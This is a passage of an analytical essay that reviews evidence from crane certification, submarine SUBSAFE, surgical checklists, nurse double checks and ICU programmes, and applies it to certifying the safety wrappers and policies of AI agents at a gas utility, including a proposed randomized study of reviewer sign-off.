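Managers can give good evidence about side effects, since they know whether they have avoided a job or asked for more money. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) found no support in interviews for reports that candidates were demanding "danger money" to take senior roles. Delays in regulatory approval were a bigger problem, especially for candidates from abroad or from less regulated industries.

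### Certified crane operators and licensed electricians

The National Safety Council's *Certification in Crane Operations* compares what people in the United States think of crane operator certification with what happened to the number of deaths. The council, a safety charity, worked with a foundation linked to the main body that certifies crane operators, so one might expect findings that favour certification.

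In November 2010, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued new rules on cranes in construction, including compulsory certification for operators. Crane deaths in construction averaged about 36 a year from 1997 to 2010 and 17 a year afterwards, a fall of 51%. Deaths per 100,000 workers also halved. This before-and-after comparison alone does not show that the rules caused the fall.

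But deaths had already been falling by about 4% a year. The midpoints of the two periods are 14 years apart, and at that rate deaths would have fallen by about 43% over 14 years without any new rule. When the council accounted for the earlier trend, it found no distinct change after 2010 or after 2018, when the certification requirement took full effect. Many operators had obtained certificates voluntarily before the rule, so certification could have contributed to the earlier decline. The data can't separate its effect from those of better equipment, training and supervision.

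People in the industry saw a much clearer effect. Of the respondents who had worked with cranes before November 2018, 68% thought job sites had become safer since certification became compulsory, and 63% thought crane incidents had become less frequent. The council sent the survey to about 42,500 certified people, advertised it elsewhere, and received 376 usable responses. The respondents may have been unusually keen on certification, and they could not easily distinguish its effect from a trend they had watched for decades. Bankers who praise an accountability regime could also be mistaking an existing trend for the regime's effect.

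Other crane studies are more encouraging but have weaknesses. California required crane operators to be certified from June 2005, and the state's safety agency compared the three years before with the three years after. NCCCO, the body that certifies operators, described sharp declines in *California crane fatalities drop after certification introduced* (2008), which the National Safety Council gives as 80% for deaths and 57% for injuries. But California has roughly an eighth of the country's people, so at the national rate it would have had only about 13 crane deaths in construction in three years, and a number that small can change a lot by chance.

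British Columbia has a better comparison. According to Crane and Hoist Canada, injury claims for the classes of crane that required a certified operator fell between the first five years of the province's certification programme and the next five, while claims for the other classes did not. A general improvement in safety on building sites should have reduced claims for both groups. The account comes from a director of the organisation that runs the programme, and other differences between the classes could explain the result. Evaluations of agents' tools should still use this kind of comparison.

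Licensing has had little visible effect on accidents among US electricians. Injuries and deaths fell between 1992 and 2007 as states tightened their requirements, but states with stricter rules had no systematic advantage in deaths or in the severity of injuries after allowing for national trends and lasting differences between states. Reported injuries were somewhat higher under stricter rules, perhaps because licensing leads to better records. States with a practical exam reported fewer injuries, but that link disappeared when the comparison included all the requirements. Local licences were associated with wages about 12% higher.

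These figures count only injuries to electricians, but licences are also meant to protect the people who live with the wiring. There seems to be even less evidence on engineers' seals. Massachusetts ended its exemption for gas work after the Merrimack Valley explosions, so researchers could compare its gas network with those of states that kept theirs, but serious accidents are so rare that an answer could take decades.

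A certificate of competence is also weaker evidence of skill than people may assume. When OSHA interviewed companies that use cranes, none of their representatives would let someone operate a crane on the basis of a certificate alone. Operators in the National Safety Council's survey most often reported greater confidence in recognising hazards and reading load charts, and least often in handling loads. An exam for certifiers of agents' tools would probably have similar strengths. People could learn from it to test unit conversions, but they would learn which station has the odd controller only by working with that particular gas network.

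### The Navy's submarine certificate

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, certifies equipment instead of people. The Navy started it after the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board. Investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater, and that the crew then could not surface. The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors had used a new ultrasonic test on 145 of them, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship, and found about 14% below standard.

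A SUBSAFE certificate covers only what keeps the sea out and what lets a flooding submarine recover. For each part it covers, the Navy needs a signature backed by evidence that someone can verify, such as the measured strength of a casting or the recorded test of a weld. The people responsible for technical standards and for safety are separate from those responsible for cost and schedule, and all of them must be satisfied before the submarine can go to sea without restrictions. Regular audits cover both the shipyards and the ships.

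From 1915 to 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes, about one every three years. It has not lost a certified submarine at sea since. The *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968, had not yet been fully certified.

This record is impressive but less conclusive than it looks. Many of the early losses involved primitive boats. Of the three submarines lost between 1946 and 1963, one had a battery fire, one collided with another ship, and only the *Thresher* sank from the kind of hull or piping failure that SUBSAFE addresses. At a rate of one such loss in 18 years, the chance of none in the next 63 would be about 3% (e^(−63/18)). If the true rate was a third of that, which one accident can't rule out, the chance would be 31%. The Navy also changed its designs and operating rules after the accident, and it had no uncertified fleet for comparison.

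SUBSAFE has not prevented people from faking evidence. Elaine Thomas, the head of metallurgy at a Tacoma foundry that made castings for submarine hulls, falsified strength and toughness results for more than 240 batches of steel over about three decades. She told investigators that she had changed some results because she thought it was "stupid" to test the steel at −100 degrees Fahrenheit. In 2022 a judge sentenced her to two and a half years in prison. The Navy did not find any hull unsafe, but it spent a lot of time and money checking.

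The gas utility's draft certificate for the set-point tool already resembles this programme. The utility could guard against someone like Thomas by having the test equipment send its results straight to the record, where the certifier can read but not edit them. The programme would be much harder to apply to a coding agent that gets new tools every week than to a submarine, whose hull stays the same for years and which the Navy can keep in port.

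### Surgical checklists

Surgery provides better experiments. Surgical teams go through the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm, for example, that they have the right patient and have counted the sponges.

Haynes and colleagues introduced the checklist at eight hospitals around the world and published the results in 2009. Deaths fell from 1.5% of 3,733 patients to 0.8% of 3,955, and complications fell from 11% to 7%. The study had no comparison hospitals. The participating hospitals had volunteered and received help introducing the checklist, and their teams knew that researchers were watching.

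Ontario then required all its hospitals to report publicly on their use of a checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each one adopted it, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Either change could have been due to chance. Hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations.

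Lucian Leape, a leading patient safety researcher, thought the most likely explanation for Ontario's result was that many teams had not really used the checklist. A nurse can tick all 19 boxes without anyone else in the room stopping to listen. Ontario also had fewer deaths to prevent than some of the hospitals in the original study, and three months may be too short for teams to change their habits.

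A Norwegian trial by Haugen and colleagues (2015) used a stronger design. Surgical specialties at two hospitals started using the checklist one after another in random order, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths in hospital also fell, but across the whole trial that drop could have been due to chance.

| Study | Outcome | Before | After | Relative fall |
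|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight volunteer hospitals | Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 47% |
| Ontario's rollout | Deaths | 0.71% | 0.65% | 8%, possibly chance |
| Norwegian trial | Complications | 19.9% | 11.5% | 42% |

The gas utility's certificate had to prevent 30% of the expected harm to be worth its cost. A certifier who matched the volunteer hospitals' results would meet that threshold, but one who matched the results of Ontario's rollout would not, even though both could complete the same form. Voluntary pilots of certification for agents will probably also show better results than a later legal requirement, because companies that volunteer care more about the result.

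### Double checks by nurses

Hospitals often make a second nurse check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent double check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses at a children's hospital give 5,140 doses and compared what they saw with the patients' records.

The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, but only 36 (1%) received an independent one. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by showing the calculation and asking whether it was right. The required double checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors.

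The odds of an error were about 29% lower when nurses chose to do a check that the rules did not require. This doesn't prove that optional checks work better, because nurses may have chosen the cases where a second look was most useful, or the more careful nurses may have asked for help more often. The study does show that a rule can fall far short of its purpose while the records look perfect.

A second certifier for the gas utility should therefore receive the wrapper and the policy before seeing the first certifier's conclusions. The two could each write down the highest pressure the agent can reach in a night, then compare answers. If one writes 210 kPa and the other writes 220 kPa, the difference probably comes from how each thinks the code counts a day.

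### Evidence, stopping work and feedback

Intensive care units in Michigan combined a checklist with the power to stop work. Doctors there put tubes called central lines into the large veins of seriously ill patients, and the tubes can cause fatal blood infections. Pronovost and colleagues (2006) asked units to follow five practices, including hand washing and removing tubes that patients no longer needed. Staff could stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. Each unit regularly received its own infection rate.

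Across 103 Michigan units, average infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of using the tubes within a year and a half. England later ran a similar programme called Matching Michigan, and infections there also fell steeply. But rates were also falling in units that had not yet joined, so the researchers thought much of the improvement was part of a wider trend. The Michigan programme had no comparison group, so a wider trend could also explain some of its improvement.

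The Michigan programme gave staff figures on how often patients were harmed, which a record of completed forms cannot provide. It also gave them a specific thing to look for and permission to interrupt someone more senior. SUBSAFE has similar features, except that its feedback comes mainly from audits and fault investigations. The American audit rule added the partner's name but gave the partner no new test to perform and no new power to refuse. Ontario's hospitals had a specific list, but they reported whether they had used it rather than how carefully.

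These comparisons can't show which change helped most, because successful programmes usually introduced several at once. A hospital that gives nurses the power to stop a surgeon may also have better managers. Still, the pattern is consistent with research on code review, where reviewers who knew what to look for seemed to find more faults.

Feedback would be the hardest of these features to reproduce for agents' tools. An intensive care unit has enough infections for staff to notice a change within months, but the gas utility might run its agent for years without a serious accident. The utility could instead count smaller events, such as calls the wrapper blocked, changes the duty engineer reversed, and differences between the pressure the agent requested and the gauge reading. The certifier should see these figures every month, including those for policies someone else signed.

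### Testing sign-off on agents

No published study seems to compare agents whose tools a certifier has signed off on with similar agents whose tools lack sign-off. The nearest experiments, by Anthropic and Yan, tested whether ordinary users blocked dangerous commands or wrote useful rules. Neither experiment gave a qualified person time to test a wrapper or held that person accountable for the result.

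A large company could run such a study fairly cheaply. It would plant one fault in each of several hundred copies of wrappers and policies, keep the copies away from live systems, and divide them at random into three groups. The first group would go through the usual automatic tests. In the second, a qualified reviewer would examine each copy but not sign for it. The third would get the same review from people who had to sign and faced a professional penalty for careless work. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of review, and the last two the added effect of signing.

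The number of copies needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of faults that get past the two groups. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold. If unsigned reviews miss 40% of faults and signed ones miss 25%, the study needs about 150 copies in each group. At 90 minutes a review, the two reviewed groups would take 450 hours of work.

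A study that measured real accidents would need to be far larger. If 0.5% of uncertified tools cause an accident in a year and certification halves that rate, the formula gives a sample of about 9,400 tools in each group, followed for a year. Only a regulator, an insurer or a very large software supplier could collect that many. A regulator could copy the Norwegian trial by introducing a certification requirement in different regions in random order and using the regions still waiting as the comparison.

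A certifier who finds planted faults, such as missing unit conversions, may still overlook a danger that nobody has thought of. Certifiers will also be more careful when they know researchers are watching, as the volunteer hospitals probably were. The company should therefore mix the planted faults with ordinary work and continue the test for at least a year, until signing has become routine.
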